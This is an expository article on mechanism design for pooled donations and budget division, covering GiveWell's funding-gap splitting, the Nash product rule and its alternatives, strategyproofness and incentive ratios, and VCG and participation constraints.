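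The case for splitting depends on what individuals would do with their money if Good Ventures paid for everything. If they moved it to charities that are nearly as good, little would be lost. GiveWell feared that the recommended charities would lose tens of millions of dollars a year in individual support, and Ali feared that donors would turn to less effective charities. Ali expected this to happen gradually, because people in experiments take time to respond to changed incentives. Neither had a direct test of how GiveWell's donors would react.

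The critique *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* argues that it is troubling for a donor trying to do good to "adopt a guarded stance and give sparingly". That fairly describes splitting, in which a donor deliberately leaves worthwhile projects unfunded so that others have a reason to pay for them. A foundation that expected few others to contribute would do better to pay for the projects itself.

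Even the one-for-one return may not last beyond the first year. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) considers funding gaps that carry over. Suppose a charity still needs next year whatever it fails to raise this year, and Good Ventures again covers half. A dollar given now reduces next year's gap by a dollar and the foundation's next grant by 50 cents. If the rest of the gap carries over again, the grant after that falls by 25 cents. By then, the original dollar has added only 25 cents to the charity's total funding.

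GiveWell and Good Ventures gave up this approach in 2016. Good Ventures now sets a budget for GiveWell's top charities based on its total giving and other priorities, rather than on the size of the charities' funding gaps.

### Why donors hide their plans

Deciding when and whether to disclose donations is a problem even when a large donor doesn't intend to fill every funding gap. In 2014, Good Ventures announced its grants before the end-of-year giving season so that individuals could not hold off giving to see what was left for it to fund. GiveWell also decided against frequent updates on how much each charity had raised, because donors might use them to offset one another's gifts. It planned to announce only when a charity was certain to raise as much as it could use well.

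That year, a donor privately told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor favoured $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift towards its own target, SCI would have raised $6.3 million, the same as without the donor. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have raised $7.3 million.

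They agreed on $6.8 million. The donor's million therefore added half a million to SCI's total and freed half a million of other people's money for other charities. This penalised an honest donor less than using the information in full would have, but someone who cared only about SCI would still have done better to say nothing.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had a similar problem with its grants. It usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding, sometimes by capping its grant at the total other donors had given. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking*, worried that some donors would "wait us out" and others would "front-run us".

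Both responses make sense. Suppose an organisation needs $10 million. If other donors have given $2 million, Open Philanthropy would give $2 million. Another $1 million from them before it decides would raise its grant by $1 million, so they should give early. But if they have already given $6 million, Open Philanthropy would give the remaining $4 million. Another $1 million from them would only reduce its grant to $3 million, so they should wait until it has paid.

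A fixed limit is harder to exploit. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures still support GiveWell itself, but they pay no more than 20% of its operating expenses, according to GiveWell (2017, updated December 2025). Other donors therefore know that these funders will not cover the remaining 80% if they wait.

### A clearing house for donations

Muehlhauser asked researchers to study these problems, noting that Ali knew of little academic work on them. Brandl and colleagues mention this request as one reason to be interested in the Nash product rule. But a rule for dividing a pool helps only if donors are willing to pool their money, or at least to follow the rule's recommendations. It is also harder to reward contributions when charities have limited room for more funding, as the clinic example in the previous section showed.

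Peters (2017), in *Economic Design for Effective Altruism*, suggested a clearing house for donations. Donors would report their budgets and rankings of charities, and the clearing house would then tell them where to give. He wrote for effective altruists, who try to use their money and careers to do as much good as possible and often rely on GiveWell's research. Many of them put off their gifts until the last minute to see which charities others would fund.

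In Peters's example, three charities, A, B and C, can each use only $1, and two donors have $1 each. Both donors like A best, but one ranks B second and the other ranks C second. Without coordination, both might give to A and waste a dollar, or each might leave A for the other to fund. A clearing house could ask each donor to give 50 cents to A and 50 cents to their second choice.

Nobody gains by waiting, because the clearing house decides on both gifts together. But the first donor, who used to wait for someone else to fund A, can now get the same result by pretending to like B best. The clearing house might then send all her money to B and leave the other donor to fund A alone, so that both of her preferred charities get everything they can use.

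Peters also considers what the clearing house should maximise. It could count only the good each donor thinks her own money does, which would make it easier to keep that money away from causes she rejects. But donors usually care about what everyone's gifts achieve together, and this measure would leave out most of the benefit of cooperating. Under this measure, Anna would get 1.5 for giving to the shelter and only 1 for giving to the food bank, so the clearing house would choose the separate gifts that leave both her and Bruno worse off.

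Benjamin Todd's simpler proposal, as summarised by Effective Altruism Concepts, is that donors should give to any charity they think is among the best for the community to fund, even if it isn't their own favourite. In effect, this asks them to behave as if they had approval preferences. If donors really have such preferences, efficiency no longer conflicts with the stronger guarantees, and Anna and Bruno would have no objection to funding the food bank. But as long as Anna still prefers the shelter, she can do better by leaving the food bank to Bruno.

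## What do the alternatives to the Nash rule gain and lose?

The Nash product rule is efficient and rewards every extra euro, but few contributors could check its result by hand. Under approval preferences, simpler rules use a set procedure to spend each person's money only on projects she approves, so they are decomposable by construction. Three such rules are well studied, and they differ in how much a person's approvals still count after her money has been spent.

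### Everyone backs her most popular project

The conditional utilitarian rule, which Conal Duddy introduced in 2015, maximises the sum of utilities among decomposable distributions. A euro adds one unit of utility for each person who accepts the project it goes to. The rule therefore gives each person's money to the most widely accepted project among those she accepts, and splits it equally if several tie.

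In the five-person example, project a has three approvals and the other projects have two each. Persons 1, 2 and 5 give to a. Person 3 splits her euro between b and c, and person 4 splits hers between b and d.

| Rule | a | b | c | d | Utilities of persons 1 to 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional utilitarian | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 3 | 13 |
| Nash product | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 3 | 13 |

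The first result is inefficient. As Brandt points out, 3.5a + 1.5b would give person 5 another 50 cents' worth and leave everyone else as well off. But a's supporters paid only €3, so the extra 50 cents would have to come from person 3 or 4, and neither accepts a. The same obstacle arises whenever this rule is inefficient. Its result has the highest sum that any decomposable distribution can achieve, so every improvement on it spends someone's money on a project she rejects. Switching to the Nash result wouldn't be an improvement in this sense, because persons 1 and 2 would each lose 50 cents' worth.

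The rule does reward contributions, and the reason is much simpler than for the Nash product rule. When someone joins, every project she accepts gains one approval and no other project gains any, so other people's money may move towards her projects but never away from them. Her own money also goes to her projects. If she later pays more, the approvals stay the same and each extra euro adds exactly one euro to the funding of her projects. In the example, persons 1, 2 and 5 each gain 2 by paying €1, and persons 3 and 4 each gain 1.5.

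Groups can do badly, however. Suppose 20 people pay €1 each. Nine are neighbours who all accept a playground, and each also accepts a bench outside her own house. Nine others accept a clinic and all nine benches, and the last two accept only the clinic. The clinic has 11 approvals, each bench has ten and the playground has nine. Each neighbour's euro therefore goes to her own bench and gives her a utility of 1, although the nine of them could have put €9 into the playground together.

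The benches beat the playground only because of approvals from people who spend all their own money on the clinic. In *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes*, Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024) use an example of this form to show that the loss can grow in proportion to the number of people. The nine neighbours would be better off leaving together, which contribution incentive-compatibility doesn't prevent. The Nash product rule would give the clinic €11 and the playground €9.

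### More weight for people who haven't spent yet

The *sequential utilitarian rule*, also called the fair utilitarian rule, gives more weight to people whose favourites are less popular. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong described it in 2002, and Brandl, Brandt, Peters and Stricker later rediscovered it. It divides the five-person pool as follows.

1. Everyone's approval starts with a weight of 1. Project a has the highest total, 3, so persons 1, 2 and 5 give it their money, and their weights stay at 1 from then on.
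2. The weights of persons 3 and 4 rise together until another project's total reaches 3. Project b gets there first, when each of them has a weight of 1.5. At that point c and d have only 2.5 each.
3. Persons 3 and 4 give their money to b.

The result is 3a + 2b, the same as under the Nash product rule. Both funded projects have a weighted total of 3 and no other project has more, so moving money can't raise the weighted sum of utilities. Any change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise that sum, so the result is efficient. The same argument works for every set of preferences.

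The rule also helps the nine neighbours. After the clinic has received its €11, their weights rise from 1. The playground, which all nine accept, reaches a total of 11 when each has a weight of about 1.22, whereas a bench would need its one remaining supporter to have a weight of 2. But the neighbours lose this protection if ten more people accept the clinic and all the benches, which raises the total to reach to 21. The benches then reach it at a weight of 2, before the playground does at about 2.33, so each neighbour again pays for her own bench.

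A more serious problem for a voluntary pool is that the rule fails both contribution incentive-compatibility and weak participation, as Brandt reports. A person's contribution can reduce the amount of money that goes to the projects she accepts. This seems to be rare. The smallest known case has five projects and 45 people, and Brandt and his co-authors found none with four projects and up to 14 people, or with five projects and up to ten.

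### Spending in rounds

In each round, the *maximum payment rule* selects the project accepted by the most people who still have money, and those people give it everything they have left. Speroni di Fenizio and Gewurz proposed the rule in 2019 to turn approvals into votes for parties, and Aziz and colleagues studied it as a way to divide a budget.

In the five-person example, persons 1, 2 and 5 first give €3 to a. The other two both accept b, while only one accepts c and only one accepts d, so b gets €2. The result is again 3a + 2b.

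The neighbours get their playground in both versions of the story. Once the clinic's supporters have paid, only the nine neighbours remain, and the playground has nine approvals while each bench has one. In general, if everyone pays €1, the members of any group that share an acceptable project have an average utility of at least half the group's combined contribution. The Nash product rule guarantees at least the full contribution, a property known as average fair share.

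Ignoring people who have paid also causes waste. Suppose the pool has four people with the preferences of person 1, four like person 3, two like person 2, two like person 4 and one like person 5. Project c has eight approvals, so it gets €8. Of the remaining five people, four accept d and three accept a, so d gets €4. The last person then gives her euro to a. Taking €4 each from c and d and splitting the €8 equally between a and b would raise her utility from 1 to 5 without hurting anyone. The waste occurs because the four people who accept both a and c no longer count towards a once they have paid for c. The sequential utilitarian rule still counts them, so it funds a before d and avoids the waste.

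In return, the maximum payment rule is predictable. When contributions are equal, every project gets a whole number of them, and anyone can check the result by counting. Gaining support can reduce a project's funding under the Nash product rule, but not under this rule or the other two alternatives. Brandt and his co-authors have found only small losses under the Nash product rule. In their smallest example, with nine people and four projects, a project's share falls from two-thirds to 65.8% after it gains support.

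The maximum payment rule also gives more consistent results when pools merge. Aziz and colleagues give an example with pools of ten and nine people. The Nash product rule gives one project 60% of the first pool and 60.8% of the second, the largest share in both. If the pools merge, its share drops to 55.8%, so its supporters might well oppose the merger. Under the maximum payment rule, the project gets 60% and 78% of the separate pools and 68% of the merged pool. Whenever the projects rank in the same order in both pools, down to a given project, this rule keeps that project's share of the merged pool between its shares of the separate pools.

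### How joining can backfire

The maximum payment rule can also leave someone worse off for joining. Suppose 17 people each pay €1, and ties go to the earlier letter. A newcomer who accepts b and d is deciding whether to add €1 of her own.

| People | Projects they accept | They pay for, without the newcomer | They pay for, with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | a | a | a |
| 2 | a, b | a | b |
| 3 | b | b | b |
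| 2 | b, d | d | b |
| 4 | c, d | d | c |
| 1 | c | c | c |

Without her, a and b tie with seven approvals, so a goes first and gets €7. Project d then has six supporters left and gets €6. Project b gets €3 and c gets €1, so €9 goes to projects the newcomer accepts.

If she joins, b has eight approvals and goes first. Its €8 includes €2 that would have gone to a, which helps her, but also the money of the two people who accept both b and d. Without those two, d has four supporters and c has five. The four who support d also accept c, so their money goes to c and d gets nothing. The newcomer has paid €1, and the money going to projects she accepts has fallen from €9 to €8.

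Both distributions are decomposable, because the four people who accept both c and d could pay for either. Decomposability therefore allows them to switch, and the newcomer loses more from that switch than she gains from her own euro and the two euros from a.

The conditional utilitarian rule avoids this because each person's choice depends only on how many approvals the projects have. Under the other two rules, it also depends on who has already paid for what, so a new participant can set off a chain of changes that ends with money leaving her projects. The Nash product rule also moves other people's money, but it never reduces the total they give to her projects.

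### How much total utility is lost?

All four rules usually produce a lower sum of utilities than the utilitarian rule. Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron (2020), in *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice*, calculated how large the loss can be. With m projects, the Nash product rule and the conditional utilitarian rule always achieve at least

2/√m − 2/m

of the highest possible sum. That is 50% with four projects, 43% with ten and 18% with a hundred. No rule that satisfies individual fair share can guarantee more than 2/√m, so these two are close to the best possible.

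The loss is greatest when one group agrees on a project and each of the others wants a different one. Suppose 110 people pay €1 each. Ten accept only a library, and each of the other hundred accepts only a project of her own. Individual fair share requires €1 for each of those hundred projects, which leaves €10 for the library. The sum of utilities is then 10 × 10 + 100 × 1 = 200. Giving all €110 to the library would produce 10 × 110 = 1,100, so the fair result achieves 18% of the maximum.

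The proof of the lower bound divides people into groups in much the same way as the maximum payment rule. Let g₁ be the number of people who accept the most-approved project. The Nash product rule gives them an average utility of at least g₁, so together they have at least g₁². Among the remaining people, let g₂ be the largest number who accept the same project. Together they have at least g₂². Repeating this until nobody is left shows that the sum of utilities is at least g₁² + g₂² + …, and it cannot exceed g₁ times the number of people. The ratio of these two bounds is lowest when there is one large group and many small ones of equal size, as in the library example. The maximum payment rule has the same lower bound. So does the conditional utilitarian rule, because the Nash result is decomposable and no decomposable distribution has a higher sum than the conditional utilitarian one.

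The maximum is a misleading standard in a voluntary pool, because the other hundred people would have no reason to keep paying for the library. Without them, the library's supporters would have a total utility of 100.

Other rules do better or worse on this measure, but that says little about whether people will pay:

- **Square roots.** A rule that maximises the sum of the square roots of utilities would give the library €55 and each other project 55 cents. The sum rises to 605, but a hundred people now pay €1 for 55 cents' worth. Michorzewski and colleagues prove that this rule always achieves at least 1/(2∛m) of the maximum. That is a better guarantee than the Nash product rule's only when there are more than about 4,000 projects.
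- **Funding in proportion to approvals.** This rule has the same lower bound as the Nash product rule. But if one person accepts a, b and c, another accepts only d and a third accepts only e, each project gets 60 cents of their €3. The supporter of d has paid €1 to give it 60 cents.
- **Equal splitting.** This rule rewards every euro, but its guaranteed fraction shrinks faster than the Nash product rule's as the number of projects grows. The egalitarian rule guarantees only 1/m.

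Typical losses of total utility are much smaller than the worst case. Michorzewski and colleagues simulated groups of up to 1,000 people whose approvals were random, reflected their distance from each project on a map, or followed one of three shared rankings. In the largest groups, with 10 or 50 projects, the conditional utilitarian rule averaged between 92% and 99% of the maximum total utility, and the Nash product rule between 85% and 97%. The lowest figures in any of these simulations were 70% and 66%, respectively. Real contributors' preferences may differ, but the simulations suggest that the conditional utilitarian rule gives up little total utility in practice.

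### How much more could everyone have?

Total utility can rise while some people lose, so a shortfall in the sum doesn't show that a distribution is inefficient. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* therefore also compares rules by the largest factor that another distribution could multiply everyone's utility by. This factor is 1 for an efficient rule, while a factor of 2 means that, in the worst case, another distribution could double everyone's utility. The paper's table also gives a fairness factor, which measures how far a rule can fall short of average fair share.

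| Rule | Efficiency factor | Fairness factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 1 | 1 |
| Sequential utilitarian | 1 | of the order of n |
| Conditional utilitarian | of the order of ∛n | of the order of n |
| Maximum payment | of the order of log n | 2 |

Here n is the number of people, and "of the order of" leaves out constant multipliers, so these entries describe how the worst case grows rather than its exact size. For the maximum payment rule, Aziz and colleagues construct a pool of 32 people and 23 projects in which everyone could have at least twice as much. With 5,120 people and 1,535 projects, everyone could have at least five times as much.

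Having few projects also limits the inefficiency. Doubling everyone's utility would double the total, so the lower bound on total utility also limits how much everyone's utility could rise at once. With ten projects, neither the conditional utilitarian rule nor the maximum payment rule can leave everyone with less than about 43% of what some other distribution would give them. Aziz and colleagues argue that severe inefficiency is therefore unlikely in real votes, which usually have few options.

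The efficiency factor is lenient because it ignores waste that hurts only some people. In the five-person example, each of the four projects is accepted by exactly one of persons 1 and 4, so their utilities always add up to 5 and they can't both gain. The conditional utilitarian rule therefore has a factor of 1 here, even though it needlessly deprives person 5 of 50 cents' worth of utility.

### When people name an ideal budget

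Approval preferences leave out how much money a person thinks each project should get. In *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*, Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues (2026) study what a rule loses by being decomposable when each person instead names her ideal division of a fixed budget. Her utility is the overlap between her ideal and the actual division. If she wants €3 for the park, each euro spent there adds to her utility up to €3, and further spending adds nothing.

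Each person controls an equal part of the budget. A division is decomposable if each person's part goes only to projects that receive no more than she wanted for them. Suppose three people control €2 each, and their ideal amounts for projects 1, 2 and 3 are (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (0, 0, 6). The division (2, 1, 3) is decomposable because the first person can pay €1 each towards projects 1 and 2, the second can pay €1 each towards projects 1 and 3, and the third can pay €2 towards project 3.

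In the worst case, the highest possible sum of utilities is n/(2√n − 1) times what a decomposable rule can guarantee, or about 5.3 times for 100 people. The worst case again has one group that agrees. With 100 people, ten want the whole budget for the same project, and the other 90 each want it all for a different one. In terms of the number of projects m, the factor is (√m + 1)/2, almost the same as under approval preferences.

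Cembrano and colleagues show that this loss is unavoidable even under a condition much weaker than decomposability. The condition requires only that the money be divided in proportion to support when each person wants the whole budget to go to a single project. Their rule GreedyDecomp is always decomposable, and its loss is no greater than this unavoidable one. It first raises spending on the project where the most people want more, and charges the person with the highest ideal amount for that project among those who still have money. As a result, later spending on a project never exceeds the amount wanted by someone who has already paid for it.

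Finding the best decomposable division is NP-hard with ideal budgets, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem is much easier under approval preferences, where each person backs the most popular project she approves of. GreedyDecomp is a fast algorithm that always achieves at least half the total utility of the best decomposable division. But the budget is the same size whoever takes part, so these results don't show whether anyone would have a reason to add her own money.

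## Can a mechanism also get people to state their preferences honestly?

All the rules described so far rely on what people say they accept. A rule is *strategyproof* if no one can gain by misstating her preferences. The utilitarian and conditional utilitarian rules are strategyproof under approval preferences, but the Nash product rule is not.

### Hiding support for a popular project

Suppose person 4 in the five-person example accepts a and b instead of b and d. Everyone still pays €1. If all five are honest, the Nash product rule gives about €3.70 to a and €0.65 each to b and c. If person 4 says she accepts only b, the rule gives €3 to a and €2 to b.

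| Person | Accepts | Utility if person 4 is honest | Utility if person 4 hides a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c | 4.35 | 3 |
| 2 | a, d | 3.70 | 3 |
| 3 | b, c | 1.30 | 2 |
| 4 | a, b | 4.35 | 5 |
| 5 | a | 3.70 | 3 |

When person 4 is honest, the rule attributes 85 cents of her euro to a and 15 cents to b. If she hides her preference for a, the whole euro goes to b. Persons 1, 2 and 5 keep funding a, and person 3 now does better to put her money into b with person 4 than to split it between b and c. Person 4 is free riding on a by misstating her preferences, though she still pays her euro.

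Lying can also bring back the waste the rule is meant to avoid. In the original example, where person 4 accepts b and d, persons 1 and 2 both have a reason to hide that they accept a. The table shows person 1's utility first, then person 2's, assuming the other three are honest.

| | Person 2 is honest | Person 2 hides a |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 is honest | 3, 3 | 2.5, 3.33 |
| Person 1 hides a | 3.33, 2.5 | 3, 3 |

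Each does better by hiding a, whatever the other does. If both hide it, the result is a + 2c + 2d, which five people could get by naming one project each. Persons 1 to 4 are exactly as well off as if both had been honest, but person 5 falls from 3 to 1. The distribution is efficient for people's stated preferences but not for their true ones.

Person 5 still has a reason to pay. The theorem on contributions holds for any preferences the others state, so her euro still raises a by at least one euro. But she loses everything cooperation had added to it.

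Under the Nash product rule, an extra approval can slightly reduce a project's share, so a supporter may also help the project by withholding approval. A person can even gain by claiming to accept a project they reject. *Fair mixing* gives a constructed example with 860 people and a computer-generated one with 36.

This second kind of lie can backfire when organisers can exclude people. Suppose one person accepts projects a and b, a second accepts only b, and a third accepts only c, and each pays €1. The egalitarian rule gives €1.50 each to b and c. If the first person claims to accept only a, each project gets €1, and she benefits from €2 of spending instead of €1.50. But if b is an evening class that admits only people who said they wanted it, she benefits only from the €1 spent on a, which is 50 cents less than if she had been honest. *Fair mixing* proves that with such exclusion, nobody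 can ever gain by lying under the egalitarian rule, but people sometimes can under the Nash product rule. Organisers can't, however, exclude people from a park or a street lamp for not having said they wanted it.

The conditional utilitarian rule gets people to state their preferences honestly without exclusion. It sends each person's money to the most-approved project on their own list. If I hide my approval of a project, other people's money may move away from it but cannot move towards it. If I falsely approve a project, I may draw their money to something I don't approve of. My own money already goes entirely to projects I approve of, so neither lie can help me.

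### Efficient, honest and fair to everyone: pick two

Brandt, Brandl, Peters and Stricker proved in 2021 that, with at least four projects and six people, no rule can be efficient and strategyproof while giving everyone a *positive share*, meaning a utility above zero.

Positive share is a very weak requirement, and any rule that satisfies contribution incentive-compatibility meets it. The theorem therefore implies that an efficient rule that rewards every contribution must sometimes also reward people for lying about their preferences.

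A short proof works with only five people if the rule treats all people alike and all projects alike, so that swapping names changes only the names in the result. It uses the example in which person 4 accepts a and b.

1. Suppose everyone is honest. Projects b and c are in the same position, because swapping them and also swapping persons 1 and 4 leaves the example unchanged. They must therefore get the same amount.
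2. Person 3 accepts only b and c, so positive share requires both to get some money. Since person 4 rejects c, she gets less than the full €5.
3. Now suppose person 4 claims to accept b and d. The stated preferences are those of the original five-person example, in which c and d are in the same position and must get equal amounts.
4. Splitting money between c and d is wasteful in that example, so efficiency requires that they get nothing.
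5. All €5 now goes to a and b, the two projects person 4 really accepts. Her lie has raised her utility to the maximum.

The proof never says how the rule divides money between a and b, so it covers every rule that treats people and projects alike.

Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong had proved a weaker version in 2005, which required the same symmetry, at least 17 projects, and individual fair share in place of positive share. They conjectured the stronger result but could not tell whether the symmetry assumptions were necessary. The five-step proof does not cover a rule that favours people with low numbers, for instance, because step 1 no longer holds.

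A computer search closed this gap. Efficiency and positive share depend only on which projects get money, and with four projects, only 15 sets can be funded. The search counted a lie as successful only if the gain was unmistakable, such as when it moved a person from less than the whole pool to all of it. This reduced a problem about amounts of money to a finite one. Brandt and his co-authors gave it to a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a long list of yes-or-no conditions can all hold together, and found that these conditions can't.

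The resulting proof uses 386 *profiles*, or lists of what each person accepts. In the first, six people accept {b}, {c}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {c, d}, respectively. Under positive share, the rule must fund both b and c. It cannot also fund both a and d, since moving that money to b and c would help the first two people without hurting anyone. The funded set must therefore be {b, c}, {a, b, c} or {b, c, d}. The proof then changes one person's statement at a time, using strategyproofness to narrow the options at each step, until all three sets have led to contradictions.

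With the symmetry assumptions, the impossibility holds even if people can only hide approvals and never invent them. Brandt and his co-authors don't know whether an efficient and decomposable rule could keep people from gaining by lying if they could only invent approvals.

Honest reporting is also easier to achieve with approval preferences. Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that when people can like some acceptable projects more than others, the only efficient and strategyproof rules let one person decide everything. Brandl and colleagues therefore set misreporting aside and studied whether people would pay.

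### How much can a liar gain?

A rule may still work well in practice if people can gain only a little by lying. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* measures this gain by the *incentive ratio*, the largest factor by which a lie can multiply a person's utility. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1.

| Rule | Incentive ratio |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 |
| Conditional utilitarian | 1 |
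| Nash product | 2 |
| Egalitarian | grows in proportion to the number of projects |
| Sequential utilitarian | grows in proportion to the number of people |
| Maximum payment | grows in proportion to the number of people |

The maximum payment rule shows how large the gains can be. It funds the most-approved project first and then ignores everyone who has paid. Suppose 40 people pay €1 each, of whom 17 approve only project a, 3 approve a and b, 18 approve b and c, and 2 approve only c. Project b has 21 approvals, so it is funded first and gets €21. Project a then gets €17, and c gets just €2.

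One of the two people who accept only c now claims to accept a as well. Project a then has 21 approvals. If the rule breaks the tie in favour of a, it funds a first, and the 18 people who accept b and c still have their money. Together with the other supporter of c, they give c €19. The liar's euro goes to a project she doesn't want, but her utility rises from 2 to 19.

Nothing like this can happen under the Nash product rule, where a lie can at most double a person's utility. The proof compares the distribution when the person is honest with the distribution when they lie. Suppose *n* people each pay €1.

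1. Take any other way of dividing the pool and work out the factor by which it changes each person's utility from the honest distribution. These *n* factors add up to at most *n*. This follows from the first-order conditions, under which s(x) is never above 1 for any project.
2. The same fact limits how much a lie can hurt the others. Applied to the distribution after the lie, it implies that moving to whatever division is best for the other *n* − 1 people would multiply their utilities by factors that add up to at most *n*. The product of these factors is then at most (*n* / (*n* − 1))ⁿ⁻¹, which is below e, or about 2.72.
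3. The lie therefore leaves the product of the others' utilities above 1/e of its highest possible value, and so above 1/e of its value under honesty. For *n* − 1 factors to have a product above 1/e, they must add up to more than *n* − 2.
4. All *n* factors add up to at most *n*, and the others' take up more than *n* − 2. The liar's own factor must be less than 2.

The same steps work when contributions are unequal. The bound also holds when people like some projects more than others or value balance between them, as long as their utilities are *concave*, meaning that a mixture of two distributions is never worth less than the average of their values. A group also cannot coordinate its lies so that every member more than doubles her utility.

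A doubling can still be a lot of money in a large pool. Suppose 20 people pay €1 each. Nine accept only a park, eight accept any of three playgrounds, and each of the other three accepts the park and a different playground. The Nash product rule gives the park €11.40 and each playground €2.87, so a person who accepts the park and the first playground has a utility of about 14.26. If she hides that she accepts the park, her playground has slightly more support than the other two, and the rule moves all the other playgrounds' money to it. The park then gets €11 and her playground €9, which raises her utility to 20 because she accepts both.

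She has gained 40%. In a version with 211 people and ten playgrounds, she pays only €1 and her utility rises from about 120 to 211, a gain of 75%. As the example grows, the gain approaches 100%.

### Could another rule do better than two?

*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* uses examples of this kind to show that three groups of rules cannot have an incentive ratio below 2.

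The first consists of all rules that satisfy average fair share, the guarantee for groups with an acceptable project in common. The second consists of rules that apply a strictly concave function, such as the square root, to each utility and maximise the sum. Some of these rules are almost utilitarian. The utilitarian rule has a ratio of 1, but a rule that raises each utility to the power of 0.999 before adding them up has a ratio of at least 2.

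The third and broadest group contains the efficient rules that treat all people alike and all projects alike, keep the same result when an unfunded project is removed, and spend at least the combined contribution of any group of people on projects that someone in that group accepts. This last condition is equivalent to decomposability, so an efficient and decomposable rule can beat the Nash product rule only by violating one of the other conditions, which are rather mild.

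A rule outside these groups can have a lower ratio. For example, one could apply the Nash product rule to part of the pool and divide the rest equally among all projects. With ten projects, applying the Nash rule to one-eleventh of the pool brings the ratio down to between 1.2 and 1.33. But the other ten-elevenths is then divided regardless of anyone's preferences, so contributors would do better to give directly.

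### How often lying pays

The bound describes the worst case. For typical cases, the same paper reports simulations of groups of 10 to 100 people choosing among ten projects. The simulations used 1,000 preference profiles for each group size under each of three assumptions: people approve each project at random with a 30% chance, they approve projects close to them in a three-dimensional space, or their rankings resemble a shared one. The table shows the results for groups of 100. The gain is the largest that any one person could get by lying, averaged over the profiles.

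| Rule | Profiles in which someone can gain | Average largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 100% | 11–18% |
| Sequential utilitarian | 70–92% | 10–17% |
| Egalitarian | 97–100% | 73–74% |
| Maximum payment | 89–99% | 29–152% |

Under the Nash product rule, someone could almost always gain by misreporting their preferences, but the largest gain in the simulations was typically only around 50%. The sequential utilitarian rule did about as well on average despite its poor worst case, but its largest gains were typically between 100% and 200%. Under the maximum payment rule, one person could multiply her utility by 37.

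These simulated liars know exactly what everyone else has said. A real contributor would have to guess, and the wrong lie could leave her worse off. In the original five-person example, person 3 accepts b and c. If she hides b, the Nash product rule gives b nothing and c €1.38, so her utility falls from 2 to 1.38.

The simulations also let only one person lie at a time, so they don't measure how much several liars together can harm an honest contributor. That harm can be large even when each liar's gain is limited. Neither person 1 nor person 2 can gain more than 20% by hiding a, but when both do it, person 5 loses two-thirds of her utility.

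### Charging people for their influence

Unlike these rules, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism charges people according to what they say. It chooses the option with the highest total stated value and charges each person for the effect of her statement on everyone else. People therefore do best by being honest, even when they state how much a project is worth to them in money.

Suppose a lamp costs €90 and is worth €60 to Anna, €40 to Bruno and €10 to Carla. The total value is €110, so the mechanism buys the lamp. In one version, each person pays the amount by which the others' combined values fall short of the cost. In the other, the pivotal mechanism, everyone pays an equal share of €30, and anyone whose stated value changes the decision also pays a tax equal to the loss that change causes the others.

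| Person | Value of the lamp | Pays in the first version | Pays in the pivotal mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | €60 | €40 | €40 |
| Bruno | €40 | €20 | €30 |
| Carla | €10 | €0 | €30 |
| Total | €110 | €60 | €100 |

Anna can't reduce her payment by understating her value. She pays €40 as long as the lamp is installed. If she claims a value so low that it isn't, she misses out on a €20 gain. The same reasoning applies to the others.

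The first version falls €30 short of the cost, and in larger groups it may raise nothing. The playground in the earlier example cost €9,000 and was worth €2,000 to each of ten families. Any nine families together value it at €18,000, so no single family's statement is needed to justify building it, and no family pays.

The pivotal mechanism covers the cost but collects €10 too much, and the group can't simply return the money, because a refund can reward lying. If Bruno and Carla shared Anna's €10 tax, Carla could say the lamp was worth only €5 to her. The group would still buy it, Anna's tax would rise to €15, and Carla's refund would grow. Spending the surplus on something else Carla values would give her the same reason to lie. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that no mechanism can always choose efficiently, make honesty everyone's best strategy, and balance its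 budget.

The pivotal mechanism also makes Carla pay €30 for a lamp worth €10 to her, so she would leave if she were free to.

Neither version rewards contributions. A person pays a charge for changing the decision, and the payment doesn't add money to anything she likes. If the five people in the original example used the mechanism to divide their €5, it would make the utilitarian choice, so person 3 would still get nothing for her euro. Nobody would owe a tax, because no single person's statement makes the others worse off.

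### Large groups in which anyone may refuse

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that a mechanism can balance its budget if honesty only has to be a person's best policy on average, given what they believe about others. But people like Carla still lose by taking part. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, examined what happens when such people can refuse to take part.

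In their model, a group must make a yes-or-no decision, and everyone has to agree. Each person privately knows what a yes is worth to her, which may be negative after she pays her share of the cost. These values are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the others. Under very mild further conditions, the probability that the group says yes when that is the right decision approaches zero as the group grows. This applies to every possible mechanism, including those that require honesty only on average.

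Suppose, for example, that a flood wall costs €80 per household, and each household values it at either €60 or €200, with equal probability. The average value is €130, so in a large group the wall is almost certainly worth building. Let L be the probability that the wall is built if a particular household reports a value of €60, and H the probability if that household reports €200.

- A household that values the wall at €60 will pay at most 60 × L on average, since it would otherwise refuse.
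- A household that values it at €200 could pretend to be one of these and come out 140 × L ahead. To keep it honest, the mechanism must leave it at least that much, so it pays at most 200 × H − 140 × L.
- Averaging the two, the mechanism collects at most 100 × H − 40 × L per household. The expected cost is 40 × H + 40 × L.

The payments can cover the cost only if H is at least a third larger than L, so each household's statement must considerably affect whether the wall goes ahead. It easily can in a group of two, but in a group of a thousand it makes almost no difference to any plan that is likely to succeed. Every household can then safely claim the low value, and the mechanism can collect only €60 towards a cost of €80.

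The best mechanism gets around this by building only when an unusually large share of households state the high value, because individual statements can affect the decision when the share is near that threshold. But such shares become very rare in large groups.

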